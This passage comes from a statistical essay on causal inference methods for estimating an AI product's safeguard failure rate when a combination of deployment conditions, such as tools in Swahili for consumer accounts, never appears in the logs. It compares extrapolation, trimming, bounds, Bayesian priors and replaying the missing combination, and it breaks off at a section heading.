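There is one equation for every effect set to zero and one unknown for every empty combination. The equations determine the unknowns exactly when $G_{u-}$ has full row rank, which means that no row can be built from the others by adding and scaling. Multiplying both sides by $G_{u-}$ and rearranging then gives

$$\bar Y_u=-(G_{u-}G_{u-}^{\mathsf T})^{-1}G_{u-}G_{o-}^{\mathsf T}\,\bar Y_o.$$

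Yu and Ding print this formula with $G_{u-}(G_{u-}^{\mathsf T}G_{u-})^{-1}$ in place of $(G_{u-}G_{u-}^{\mathsf T})^{-1}G_{u-}$. The printed version is a mistake, because full row rank guarantees that $G_{u-}G_{u-}^{\mathsf T}$ has an inverse but not that $G_{u-}^{\mathsf T}G_{u-}$ does. The two versions agree if the number of empty combinations equals the number of zero effects, as in the example here, which has one of each, and the example that Yu and Ding solve in their supplement. But with four conditions and one empty combination, there are five zero effects (four three-way interactions and one four-way), so the printed formula would require inverting a five-by-five matrix of rank one, which is impossible.

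Their Proposition 1 puts the solution back into the definition of the effects. With the same correction, it reads

$$\tau_+=\frac{1}{2^{k-1}}\left[G_{o+}^{\mathsf T}-G_{u+}^{\mathsf T}(G_{u-}G_{u-}^{\mathsf T})^{-1}G_{u-}G_{o-}^{\mathsf T}\right]\bar Y_o$$

where $\tau_+$ is the list of effects that the analyst keeps. Each of these effects is therefore a weighted sum of the observed rates alone, just as the main effect of tools was. If the list includes the overall mean, that entry comes out doubled.

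The proposition changes how conversations enter the weighting estimator. In a complete log, each conversation counts as either plus or minus for an effect. When a combination is missing, each conversation instead contributes in proportion to the coefficient for its combination. For the main effect of tools, conversations in four combinations get double weight, and those in the other three get zero weight. Yu and Ding's large-sample theory and variance estimator otherwise stay the same. The assumptions are weaker, because positivity and the absence of unmeasured confounding have to hold only for the combinations that occur in the log.

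Yu and Ding note that the rank condition can hold only if there are at least as many observed combinations as effects to estimate. This count leaves out the overall mean, which is also unknown. With three conditions, there are three main effects, three pairwise interactions and the mean, so six observed combinations would satisfy the rule but couldn't determine all seven unknowns.

An equivalent check is to take the columns for the mean and the effects to be kept, delete the rows for the empty combinations, and see whether the columns are still linearly independent. If interactions among three or more conditions are assumed to be zero, ten conditions have only 56 unknowns, so 56 suitable combinations could be enough and the other 968 could be empty. A set of 56 combinations that all had tools on would not be suitable, because the log would contain no information about the effect of tools.

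Many analysts make this kind of assumption without noticing. Pashley and Bind (2021), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, warn that regressions fitted to data with missing combinations implicitly fill in the missing outcomes. A regression on the seven rates with main effects and pairwise interactions would also predict 115 for the missing one, but Yu and Ding's approach at least makes the assumption explicit.

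### Extrapolation by another route

Yu and Ding's weights on conversations are never negative, but estimating the rate for the missing combination still means extrapolating from the other combinations. The formula for $x$ adds four observed rates and subtracts three, so the result is not an average of them. It is 115, while the largest of the seven observed rates is 90.

With other numbers, the formula can give an impossible result. If the four rates added were 10, 30, 25 and 15, and the three subtracted were 40, 30 and 20, the estimated failure rate would be −10. The estimate is also affected by sampling error in all seven rates, and it would change if the analyst assumed the simple pattern for ratios between rates instead of differences. Balancing the conversations perfectly would solve none of these problems, because it only makes the seven known rates more trustworthy.

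### When two conditions never occur together

Now suppose that the operator has never offered tools in Swahili to anyone. Business accounts lose their rate of 90, and six combinations remain. Yu and Ding's supplement considers the same pattern of gaps. The assumption of no three-way interaction still supplies one equation, but there are two unknowns. If $y$ is the missing rate for businesses, the equation reduces to

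$$x=y+25.$$

This fixes the difference between the two missing rates but not the rates themselves. The main effect of tools is $5+y/2$, so it could be 35, 50 or almost any other value.

The cause is aliasing. Write $z_1$ for tools and $z_2$ for language, with $+1$ for tools on and for Swahili, and $-1$ for the alternatives. The pair $(+1,+1)$ never occurs, so these are the only possibilities:

| Tools $z_1$ | Language $z_2$ | Interaction $z_1z_2$ | $-1-z_1-z_2$ |
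| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last two columns are identical. In the available data, then, the interaction between tools and language is indistinguishable from a particular mixture of the mean and the two main effects. Substituting into a model for the failure rate makes this explicit:

$$\beta_0+\beta_1z_1+\beta_2z_2+\beta_{12}z_1z_2=(\beta_0-\beta_{12})+(\beta_1-\beta_{12})z_1+(\beta_2-\beta_{12})z_2.$$

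We can estimate only the three differences in brackets from the log. Adding 10 to all four coefficients leaves every observed rate unchanged but raises the rate for tools in Swahili by 40. Account type doesn't affect this argument, because the same combination of tools and language is missing for both kinds of account. Ten million more conversations in the same six combinations would make our estimates of the differences more precise, but we still couldn't estimate the individual coefficients.

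An analyst could get an answer by also assuming that the interaction between tools and language is zero. Tools would then add as much in Swahili as in English (30 for businesses and 40 for consumers), so their main effect would be 35, and the missing rates would be 60 for businesses and 85 for consumers. In the example with seven known rates, this interaction was 15 and the main effect was 50, so the extra assumption would make the estimate of the main effect 15 too low.

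Wu disputes the traditional view, dating from David Finney's work in 1945, that only further runs can separate aliases. Wu's method replaces main effects and interactions with conditional effects, such as the effect of tools in Swahili only. In a filtration experiment, it needed three effects where the usual analysis needed five, and it fitted about equally well. The result was also easier to interpret, for example as stirring speed mattering only at a low concentration of formaldehyde.

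This can be a sensible way to choose between explanations, but it relies on a preference for the simpler one. The log with six combinations has no conversations in Swahili with tools, and renaming the effects doesn't add any. Every value of the interaction between tools and language therefore fits the log equally well, provided that the other coefficients change with it. The simplest value is zero, which is wrong in the invented example.

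### What the log can test

The seven-rate log can test the stronger assumption that there are no interactions at all. In that case, tools would add the same amount everywhere, as would Swahili and a consumer account. The log allows three comparisons, in harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations:

- Among business accounts, tools add 30 more in Swahili than in English.
- In English, tools add 10 more for consumers than for businesses.
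- Without tools, Swahili adds 5 more for consumers than for businesses.

If there were no interactions, all three figures would be zero apart from noise. If the rates were precise enough, we could reject the assumption from the figure of 30 alone.

The general formula also shows this conflict. Setting all four interactions to zero gives four equations for the missing rate, with solutions of 55, 95, 105 and 115. The corrected formula takes their average, 92.5. The disagreement among the four solutions is the best evidence that the assumption is wrong, and an analyst who saw only the average would miss it.

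We can't use this log to test the weaker assumption that only the three-way interaction is zero. That assumption leaves seven unknowns to match seven rates, so it always fits perfectly. If the log has the two gaps from the previous example, we can't test the interaction between tools and language either, but we can still test the other two pairwise interactions.

More conditions can make the assumption partly testable. With four conditions, one empty combination and no interactions above order two, there are 15 observed rates and 11 unknowns. Setting the five higher-order interactions to zero gives five equations, each of which can be solved for the missing rate. Large differences between the five values would count against the assumption.

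Agreement would be much weaker evidence. Suppose a safeguard fails only for consumers who use tools in Swahili, and the logs contain no such cases. The other combinations could follow a simple pattern perfectly, and every test would pass, however high the failure rate in the missing combination was. This kind of failure is the main reason for an operator to worry about an empty combination.

Box and Hunter wrote that calling certain effects negligible in advance would usually be "too strong", and that experimenters entertain the possibility tentatively and check it as evidence comes in. Their experimenters could run the other half of the combinations when the results were ambiguous. The principle was part of a sequence of experiments, and an operator who applies it to a fixed log omits the later ones.

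### The simulation with an empty combination

Yu and Ding reran their three-condition simulation with one of the eight combinations missing. They made the third condition present whenever the first two were both present. They kept the sample size of 1,000 and the three outcome models.

| Outcome model | Bias in the three main effects | Coverage of 95% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 0.002, 0.000, 0.004 | 93–94% |
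| Effects vary with features | −0.008, −0.001, 0.000 | 95–96% |
| Features represented wrongly | 0.044, −0.023, 0.005 | 92–96% |

These results show that losing one combination in eight need not damage the estimates. The largest bias, 0.044, comes from the choice of features, which caused a similar bias when the data were complete.

The simulation doesn't test the assumption that high-order interactions are zero, because all three outcome models contain only main effects and so make every interaction zero. Keeping only main effects also sets four effects to zero when only one combination is empty. The printed formula can't be computed in that case, so the code presumably used a correct version.

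A harder test would include a three-way interaction and measure how far the estimates moved. We can work this out algebraically for the invented log. If the true rate for Swahili-speaking consumers with tools were 200, the true main effect of tools would be 71, but a longer log would only narrow the confidence interval around 50.

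## The case for asking only about what the log contains

The figure of 115 for Swahili-speaking consumers with tools depends on an assumption that nobody can test with this log. Instead of estimating the missing rate, the operator can either ask a narrower question that requires only the seven observed combinations, or keep the original question and report the full range of answers across all possible values of the missing rate.

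### Which experiment the log resembles

Researchers with observational data often start by asking which randomised experiment the data could have come from. Pashley and Bind apply this idea to data with missing combinations. The invented log couldn't have come from a full factorial experiment, but it could have come from one that ran only some of the combinations. In a fractional factorial design, the experimenter runs a regular subset, such as half of the combinations, and uses it to estimate every effect, while an incomplete factorial design can use a different subset for each effect.

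Pashley and Bind describe three ways to estimate a main effect when one of eight combinations is empty. For tools in the invented log, they give different answers:

| Combinations used | Calculation | Estimate | What it equals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A regular half | (60 + 90)/2 − (10 + 45)/2 | 47.5 | Main effect minus the interaction between account type and language |
| All three groups seen with and without tools | (30 + 40 + 60)/3 | 43.3 | Main effect minus a third of the sum of all interactions involving tools |
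| English-speaking consumers and Swahili-speaking businesses | (40 + 60)/2 | 50 | Main effect minus the three-way interaction |

The figure of 43.3 is the average effect of tools in the three groups that have them, and it stays correct whatever would happen in the empty combination. It only becomes an estimate of the main effect if the interactions involving tools are zero or cancel out. (Pashley and Bind's formula for this design wrongly includes the interaction between the other two conditions, which drops out of every comparison with and without tools.)

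The regular half can give a badly misleading estimate. In this example, it puts the effect of a consumer account at 2.5, although the three direct comparisons in the log give 10, 15 and 20. The estimate is low because it equals the effect of account type minus the interaction between tools and language, which is large here.

If high-order interactions are likely to be small, Pashley and Bind prefer the last design in the table. It gives the same result, 50, as filling in the missing rate, but the analyst can report that result as an average for two groups of users without making any claim about other users.

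If each effect uses a different subset, the analyst must either make the requests comparable across all seven combinations or balance each subset separately, which makes it hard to analyse the effects together. A regular half needs only four comparable groups, but getting them can still mean discarding much of the data. Pashley and Bind studied four pesticides and body mass index in 1,259 people, and one of the 16 combinations contained a single person. Choosing a half that avoided this combination left 523 people. They then dropped people until a test no longer detected differences in age, gender and smoking, which left 169, with only three in the smallest group.

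A regression can hide the choice of design. If the analyst asks for every interaction, the software has to drop a term, which in effect sets it to zero. With conditions coded as −1 and +1, which term it drops may depend on the order in which the analyst entered the terms. The main effect of tools is 50 without the three-way interaction and 35 without the interaction between tools and language, though both versions fit the seven rates perfectly. Pashley and Bind warn that the usual output doesn't show how the dropped effects mix with the remaining ones, although an analyst can work this out from the table of signs behind the regression.

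All of these designs assume that the missing combination could exist. If the operator's tools could not work for Swahili-speaking consumers, a main effect averaged over all eight combinations would include a product that could not exist. The analyst would then have to define the effect over only the possible combinations.

### Trimming and overlap weights

Gaps can also occur for particular kinds of request. If almost every request about breaking into computer systems runs with tools, the few without tools get very large weights. Trimming avoids this by dropping conversations whose estimated probability of having tools is close to 0 or 1.

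Some evidence for this comes from a setting close to a deployment log. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compares observational estimates with an experimental benchmark. Trimming at cut-offs of 0.026 and 0.974 removed 32% of the observational sample, and the raw difference between groups was much further from the benchmark without trimming. But trimming can leave a very small sample. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) reports that trimming a well-known data set on job training kept only 11–16% of the units, so the result described that minority and did not recover the original effect.

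Overlap weights avoid a sharp cut-off. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2014) proposed weighting each unit by its probability of receiving the other treatment. A conversation that had tools despite a 1% chance of having them would get a weight of 100 under inverse probability weighting, but its overlap weight is 0.99. Conversations with a near 50% chance of having tools count most overall.

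In the invented data on English business conversations, about 36% of ordinary requests and 83% of risky ones had tools. Overlap weights would reduce the share of risky requests from 30% to about 21%. The estimated effect of tools would fall from 30 to about 24 per 10,000, and its standard error from 2.4 to 2.0. The estimate would be more precise, but it would give less weight to the requests for which tools are most harmful.

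Li and Li (2018), in *Propensity Score Weighting for Causal Inference with Multiple Treatments*, extend the method to several treatments. If $\pi_z(X)$ is again the probability of combination $z$ for a conversation with features $X$, the weight is

$$w_z(X)=\frac{1/\pi_z(X)}{\sum_{z'}1/\pi_{z'}(X)}.$$

Every overlap weight lies between zero and one. In the factorial simulation in *Propensity score weighted Cox regression for survival outcomes in observational studies*, overlap weighting stayed stable as the groups became less alike. But an empty combination has a probability of zero for every conversation. Including it makes the sum of inverse probabilities infinite and reduces the weights in all the other combinations to zero. The analyst therefore has to leave it out, and gets comparable rates for the other seven combinations but none for the empty one.

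### Whether the new population is the right one

Critics of this approach call it "moving the goalposts". In simulations by Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, 95% intervals after trimming contained the effect for the trimmed population 91–97% of the time. They contained the original effect 37% of the time with 500 observations and only 5% with 5,000, because more data narrowed the intervals around the trimmed population's effect.

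Defenders reply that the new population is often worth studying. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use*, argue that doctors most need evidence about patients who could plausibly receive either treatment. Analysts can publish a table of the weighted population's features before looking at any outcomes, so readers can judge whether that population is relevant. Lu and colleagues recommend computing overlap weights even when the full population is the main target, because a large gap between the two estimates is a warning. The gap between 30 and 24 in the invented data would be such a warning.

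The medical argument carries over poorly to deployment logs. Doctors' uncertainty about a patient is a reason to study that patient, but requests may run both with and without tools only because of how the product is set up. The operator may care most about the requests that overlap weights count least. The new population also excludes the Swahili-speaking consumers whom the decision concerns.

### Changing the population only where necessary

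Barnard, Huling and Wolfson (2025), in *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations*, propose a compromise that keeps the whole log's averages as targets for some features but not others. Suppose risky requests make up 30% of the log but are so rare among requests without tools that no non-negative weights can raise their share there to 30%. The analyst can keep the log's averages as targets for topic and length, but only require the share of risky requests to be the same with and without tools. That share is then whatever results from the most even weights that meet these conditions. If the analyst drops the target for every feature and only requires the two groups to match, the method becomes a form of overlap weighting.

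Under a linear model of the outcome, these weights still recover the original effect if the released features don't change the effect of the treatment. Risk would be a bad feature to release in the invented data, because tools add far more failures for risky requests than for ordinary ones. Barnard and colleagues offer an algorithm that releases features one at a time until a solution exists. It can release the feature that best predicts treatment or the one that seems to change the effect least. The first rule could easily lead to releasing risk, since risky requests are much more likely to have tools.

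In 72 simulated scenarios, when the researchers released the correct features, the method had the lowest error for the original effect in almost all scenarios where a solution existed. But the population can still change a lot, as it did in a real application. Barnard and colleagues wanted to apply the results of a trial of intensive follow-up care to patients at a Midwestern health centre. Non-white people made up 84.9% of the trial's participants and 13.6% of the centre's patients. Releasing race alone gave a weighted population that was about 80% non-white, which they describe as "slightly modified". It's hard to agree, because on race this population is much closer to the trial than to the health centre.

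In the invented log, an analyst could treat tools as the treatment and fix the total weight on consumers at half and the total weight on Swahili at half, while letting the share of Swahili-speaking consumers vary. That share has to be zero because none of them have tools. The only possible weighting is then half on English-speaking consumers and half on Swahili-speaking businesses, which gives 50 again. This equals the original main effect only if the three-way interaction is zero, which is the assumption the analyst wanted to avoid.

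### Bounds on the original effect

An analyst can also keep the original question and give up on a single answer. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, estimate the part of an effect that the data support and assume the worst and best cases for the rest. For a yes-or-no outcome, the missing failure rate must lie between 0 and 10,000 per 10,000. In the example, this gives

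$$21.25=\frac{85+0}{4}\ \le\ \tau_{\text{tools}}\ \le\ \frac{85+10{,}000}{4}=2{,}521.25.$$

Susmann and colleagues show that the width of the range equals the share of the population without support. Here that share is a quarter, or 2,500 in 10,000, because the main effect gives equal weight to four groups of users and one of them never has tools.

At the lower bound, where tools prevent every failure among Swahili-speaking consumers, tools still raise the average failure rate by about 21 per 10,000. The main effect of tools is therefore positive whatever we assume about interactions. The direction of the main effect of account type is unknown, because it could be anywhere between −11.25 and 2,488.75 per 10,000. These ranges treat the seven observed rates as exact, so sampling error would widen them.

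The upper bound is useless because failures are rare, and nobody expects every conversation in the empty combination to be harmful. If the operator assumes that the missing rate is at most 450, five times the highest observed rate, the upper bound on the main effect of tools falls to 133.75.

Almost all of that improvement comes from the number five, so the operator needs to justify it. In *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025) ask how sharply outcomes would have to change outside the supported region to overturn a finding, then compare this with how sharply they change inside it. If the operator's limit for the main effect were 100, only a rate above 315 in a missing combination, three and a half times the highest observed rate, would push the effect past it.

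Koo and colleagues use a similar limit to bound the unsupported part of an effect. They study changes to continuous exposures, such as cutting pesticide use by 20%. For each person whose new exposures would fall outside the well-supported region, they find a nearby point inside it. They assume that the average outcomes at the new exposures and at the nearby point differ by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between them. They average the resulting ranges over everyone and add the supported part to get bounds on the original effect.

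They applied this to data on 259 women in California to estimate how exposure to seven classes of pesticide affects the risk of hypertension. Cutting exposure to all seven by 20% kept at least 97% of the women inside the supported region. Cutting only neonicotinoids by the same amount put nearly half outside it, because exposures to several of the classes tend to rise and fall together. In a standard analysis, cuts in neonicotinoids of 8% or more lowered the risk of hypertension. With the main choice of $L$, the bounded analysis no longer showed whether the cut raised or lowered the risk once it reached 12%.

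Tools and language have no natural distance, so this method does not transfer directly, but the operator can assume a limit on how much switching one condition changes the failure rate. The largest change in the log from a single switch is a factor of four, from 10 to 40. Swahili-speaking consumers without tools have a rate of 45, so if the same limit holds for the missing combination, its rate can't exceed 180. The main effect of tools would then be at most 66.25. However, a true rate of 200 would break this limit, and Koo and colleagues acknowledge that observed data generally can't show whether a chosen limit is large enough.

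### What the operator can decide

The narrower estimate suits decisions about existing access. If the operator withdraws tools from the three groups that have them, and the groups have equal traffic, it can expect harmful outputs to fall by an average of 43.3 per 10,000.

The bounds without a cap also support the conclusion that tools raise the average failure rate across all four groups. This could justify spending on safeguards for tools in general, but not giving tools to a new group.

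Even with the capped bounds, an operator deciding whether to launch should set a limit on the missing rate rather than on the main effect. The main effect counts Swahili-speaking consumers as only a quarter of the average, so it can be low even when their rate is high. If the operator accepted any main effect below 150, the capped upper bound of 133.75 would meet that limit, yet the missing rate could still be 450, or about one harmful conversation in 22. The upper bound on the missing rate is the cap, so the decision depends on whether the operator has good reasons for the cap.

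## The case for borrowing a different structure

An analyst may be unable to justify either a cap on the failure rate for the missing combination or the assumption that the three-way interaction is zero. The extra information can instead come from similarities between users, a probability distribution for the unknown interaction, or measurements taken between the condition and the failure.

### Few effects and similar users

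Agarwal, Agarwal and Vijaykumar (2024), in *Synthetic Combinations*, estimate how each of $N$ units would respond to each of $2^p$ combinations of $p$ conditions. A unit can be anything that appears in the data under several combinations, such as a person who has rated several sets of films. The outcome of unit $n$ under combination $z$ is

$$Y_n(z)=\sum_{S}\alpha_{n,S}\prod_{j\in S}z_j+\varepsilon_n(z)$$

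where $S$ runs over all sets of conditions, each $z_j$ is $-1$ or $+1$, and $\varepsilon_n(z)$ is noise. This is a Fourier expansion, and it can represent any pattern of outcomes. Apart from the mean, each coefficient is half of a main effect or an interaction. If the missing rate in the invented log were 115, the coefficient for tools would be 25.

The method assumes that at most $s$ of these coefficients are nonzero for each unit. The nonzero coefficients can be of any order, and the analyst doesn't have to know which they are, whereas Yu and Ding choose the zeros in advance. The method also assumes that the units resemble one another, in that every unit's list of coefficients is a mixture of $r$ underlying lists.

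The analyst first looks for donors, which are units with enough data to estimate their coefficients well. For each donor $u$, a sparse regression called the lasso solves

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \frac{1}{|\Pi_u|}\sum_{z\in\Pi_u}\Big(Y_u(z)-\sum_S\alpha_S\prod_{j\in S}z_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_S|\alpha_S|$$

where $\Pi_u$ is the set of combinations observed for that donor. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. The fitted coefficients then predict the donor's outcome under every combination. For any other unit, the analyst finds weights on the donors that reproduce the outcomes it did have, and applies the same weights to the donors' predictions for the combination it lacks. To avoid fitting noise, this second regression uses only the few main patterns among the donors.

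As a very small example, suppose business accounts are the only donor in the invented log. Their rates are 10, 40, 30 and 90, and consumers have rates of 20, 60 and 45 for the first three combinations. Multiplying the business rates by 1.52 brings them closest to the consumer rates (15, 61 and 46), so the predicted rate for Swahili-speaking consumers with tools is 90 × 1.52, or about 137.

Combining the two assumptions saves a great deal of data when there are many conditions. Take 10,000 units, 20 conditions and ten non-zero coefficients per unit. Ignoring constants, logarithms and powers of $r$, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to these quantities:

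| Method | Formula | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate lasso for each unit | $N\times s^2p$ | 20 million |
| Matrix completion, which uses only the similarity between units | $N+2^p$ | 1.06 million |
| Synthetic Combinations | $N+s^2p$ | 12,000 |

Three conditions give only $2^3 = 8$ combinations, so there is no such saving. The guarantee for units that aren't donors is also weak with so few combinations. Part of its error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of combinations observed for the unit, so observing all eight instead of one reduces that part by a factor of only about 1.7.

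The guarantees also hold only for some patterns of missing combinations. The missing combination's pattern of signs, restricted to the donor's non-zero coefficients, must be a weighted sum of the observed combinations' patterns. Different effects must be nearly uncorrelated across a donor's combinations, and the relationship between a unit and its donors must carry over to the combinations that the unit lacks. Assigning enough combinations at random meets these conditions with high probability, but combinations determined by product settings and user habits may not meet them.

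Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 854 users' ratings of 29,516 sets of five films. They held back 20% of each user's ratings and used the rest to predict them. The typical error was 0.30 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.38 for two matrix completion methods and 0.43 for the lasso alone. The sets contain at most 295,160 of the roughly 79 million possible pairs of films, so many held-back sets probably included pairs that nobody had rated together. This is encouraging, but a person's rating of a set is probably close to the average of their ratings of the films in it. The failures of a safeguard that fails only when two conditions coincide would be much harder to predict.

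### What could be a unit in a log

A unit could be an account, a business customer with many employees, or a class of request. A conversation can't be one, because it runs under only one combination of deployment conditions.

If the units are accounts, account type is a fixed property of the unit, which leaves tools and language as the conditions. Business accounts that have used tools in both languages can then be donors for consumers, as in the calculation that gave 137. The method allows for some hidden confounding, such as riskier accounts using tools more often. But it doesn't allow for users turning tools on for their riskier requests, because that choice depends on the request as well as the account. Many accounts will also have used only one language. A business customer with employees in several countries would cover more combinations, but the problem with risky requests would remain.

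If the units are classes of request, such as questions about breaking into computer systems, comparisons stay within a class and this selection does less harm. But no class contains conversations between Swahili-speaking consumers and a model with tools, so the estimate of that rate depends entirely on the lasso. With any one of the eight coefficients set to zero, the other seven can fit the seven known rates exactly. As the penalty approaches zero, the lasso solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which puts the missing rate between 45 and 55. Tools would then add at most 10 for Swahili-speaking consumers, although they add 60 for Swahili-speaking businesses.

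### A prior instead of a zero

A Bayesian analyst gives the three-way interaction $\delta$ a prior, which is a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data. The missing rate is $115+4\delta$. If the prior for $\delta$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 10, the missing rate has a 95% interval of 37 to 193 and a 2% chance of exceeding 200. With a standard deviation of 20, that chance is 14%. The log can't show which prior is better. (The wider prior also allows negative rates, which a model of the logarithm of the rate would avoid.)

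A July 2026 post in *Survey Statistics*, a series on Columbia University's statistics blog, considers a sample divided by age and sex that contains no old women. Weighting each cell separately would mean dividing by zero. Raking, which matches only the totals for age and sex, is correct if the difference between women and men is the same at both ages. Energy balancing, which makes the whole weighted sample resemble the population, is correct if old women are roughly the average of old men and young women. In the Bayesian model, the interaction's posterior (its distribution after seeing the data) equals its prior, so the estimate includes the uncertainty about whether the effects of age and sex simply add together. Jared Huling, who co-developed energy balancing, commented that there are only a few ways to deal with such a gap: change the quantity being estimated or extrapolate with a model.

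The choice of prior is easier to defend if it draws on other interactions. An early blog post, *partial pooling* (2004), let interactions be larger when the main effects were larger, and mostly found that pattern in data on public spending by US state and year. Its goal was to allow complex interactions instead of setting all those beyond pairs to zero. *Continuous-Time Bayesian Networks with Structured Shrinkage Priors for Modelling Multimorbidity Trajectories* (2026) uses priors that pull interactions more strongly towards zero as their order rises. With ten conditions there are 120 three-way interactions, and if the log determines most of them, their spread suggests a scale for the rest. This doesn't work with three conditions, because there is only one three-way interaction.

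Evidence for such priors is mixed. An August 2026 post in *Survey Statistics* describes simulations with many empty cells, in which priors that exclude a high-order interaction when one of its main effects is absent did better than independent priors. *Priors and parameterizations for Bayesian regression with categorical variables and interactions* (2026) found that similar extra shrinkage seemed to help when samples were small or there were no interactions. An operator worried about one unusually dangerous combination can't assume there are no interactions.

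### Conditions that act on separate parts of the system

Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, assume that the distribution of the measured variables $x$ is a product of factors, each of which depends on only some of the conditions. Suppose one factor involves account type and tools, and another involves tools and language. The factors then cancel to give

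$$p(x;\text{consumer, tools, Swahili})\ \propto\ \frac{p(x;\text{consumer, tools, English})\;p(x;\text{business, tools, Swahili})}{p(x;\text{business, tools, English})}.$$

If $x$ is just whether the output was harmful, this gives a rate of about 135. The same assumption predicts about 60 for Swahili-speaking consumers without tools, but the logged rate is 45. Adding a third factor for account type and language removes the conflict and lowers the missing rate to about 101. This version assumes no three-way interaction in the odds of failure, whereas the figure of 115 came from assuming none in the rates.

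The method is more interesting when $x$ includes intermediate variables, such as how the model interpreted a request or whether it refused. The failure must then depend on the conditions only through those variables. The main theorem requires the log to contain every setting of the conditions within each factor, with the other conditions at their baseline. It also requires the same values of $x$ to be possible under every combination, so $x$ can't include tool calls, which can't happen without tools.

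Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues tested their models on simulators fitted to two biological systems. They trained on the baseline and on each condition switched on alone, then predicted outcomes with several switched on together. In one system, the effects were clearly not additive, and a model without structural assumptions extrapolated poorly. In the other, that model did surprisingly well and was almost indistinguishable from linear regression. Both kinds of simulator followed the assumed factors, so the tests don't show what happens when an analyst assumes the wrong ones.

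### Anaesthesia without surgery

Intermediate variables can help even when two conditions always occur together. Pregnant women who have their appendix or gallbladder removed receive general anaesthesia, and the available data include no women who had anaesthesia without surgery. Pitts, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing an extreme positivity violation*, tried to determine whether the surgery or the anaesthesia explains a higher rate of behavioural disorders in the women's children. They used US Medicaid records to compare 31,494 exposed children with 14.3 million unexposed ones.

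Their method uses events that follow the operation, such as infections, long hospital stays and preterm birth. It assumes that surgery affects the child's risk only through these events, and that anaesthesia doesn't affect the events at all. If so, women who had anaesthesia alone would have the same events as women who had neither, and their children would have the same risk, given those events, as children exposed to both. With $m$ for the events and $c$ for background features, the risk under anaesthesia alone is

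$$\sum_{m,c}\Pr(Y\mid m,\text{both},c)\,\Pr(m\mid\text{neither},c)\,\Pr(c).$$

This is called the separable-effects approach. By age ten, anaesthesia raised the risk of a diagnosis by an estimated 13% (95% interval 10% to 16%), surgery by 2%, and the two together by 16%. But if surgery raised the risk by 13% through some unmeasured route, the estimated effect of anaesthesia would disappear. Pitts and colleagues suggest inflammation and paracetamol use as possible routes, and don't claim to have fully solved the problem. They also can't estimate the effect of surgery without anaesthesia, because some of the complications never occur in the unexposed group.

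An operator could try similar reasoning to estimate the failure rate in Swahili conversations with tools. If language affects failures only through an intermediate variable that tools don't affect, the operator can take that variable's distribution from Swahili conversations without tools, and the failure rate at each of its values from English conversations with tools.

Tool calls are poor candidates for this variable because tools affect them. Fetching a page also doesn't capture the whole effect of language. In the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers more often in Swahili than in English even after it had fetched the page. A safety classifier's score for the opening request might be better, if the operator records it before any tool use. The best candidate may be the English translation of each request, in a product that passes only the translation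 to the model.

We can test part of the assumption with the log. Without tools, English and Swahili conversations with the same value of the intermediate variable should fail at the same rate. We don't know whether this still holds with tools.

### When nobody has tools in Swahili

Suppose again that the operator has never offered tools in Swahili to anyone, which removes the rate of 90 for business accounts. Their remaining rates are 10 with neither condition, 40 with tools and 30 in Swahili. Each method in this table fits those three rates perfectly:

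| Method | Missing rate | Assumption that determines the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasso, conditions coded −1 and +1 | 0 to 20 | The smallest total of coefficients is right |
| Energy balancing | About 35 | Neighbouring combinations have similar rates |
| Lasso, conditions coded 0 and 1 | 60 | The interaction is zero |
| Bayesian regression, conditions coded 0 and 1 | Centred on 60 | The prior for the interaction is right |
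| Separate factors for tools and language | About 119 | Each condition multiplies the odds of failure |

Similarity between users no longer helps Synthetic Combinations, because no donor has had tools in Swahili. The second regression only carries over the lasso's estimates for the donors. Because of aliasing, the observed rates can't correct those estimates unless one of the four coefficients is known to be zero. Agarwal and colleagues advise against estimates for units that do badly in cross-validation, but that test can't detect this problem because it uses only observed combinations.

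The two lasso results differ only because of the coding. With 0 and 1, the interaction affects only the missing combination, so the penalty sets it to zero. With −1 and +1, it affects every combination, and a negative interaction allows smaller main effects. A Bayesian prior can have the same effect. With −1 and +1 coding and the same prior spread for the main effects and the interaction, the failure rate for the missing combination is centred on about 27. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) points out that Bayesian learning about a parameter is possible even when the data don't identify it. The apparent learning about the interaction comes from the prior and the coding, so its posterior equals its prior only if the prior treats the interaction as independent of everything the log can determine.

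Experiments on one condition at a time might not be enough to determine the joint effect. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) gives two models that agree on all observational data and on every experiment that sets one variable, but disagree when an experiment sets both. The paper proves that the joint effect can be determined if effects are additive, but the proof also requires the same combinations to occur in the observational data and in every experiment, so it doesn't apply when a combination is empty.

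*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) presents a method for learning interactions from data in which only one variable is active at a time. The method uses the whole distribution of outcomes instead of just the average. Its error in predicting the effects of drug combinations was 1.05 on one data set, compared with 1.68 for an additive model, but on another its error was 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the additive model. The theory requires continuous variables, such as doses, whereas tools are either on or off. For a yes-or-no harm label, the whole distribution also contains no more information than the rate of harm.

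## The case for running the missing combination

All the methods so far estimate the missing rate from conversations that ran under other combinations. In medicine there is often no alternative. Nobody could, for example, give pregnant women anaesthesia without surgery as an experiment. An operator, however, can run an AI system again, so on this view testing the missing combination is better than extrapolating to it. The operator can take a stored request from a Swahili-speaking consumer, switch on the tools and record what the model does. A few thousand such replays would give an estimate of the missing rate without any assumption about interactions.

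### How to replay each condition

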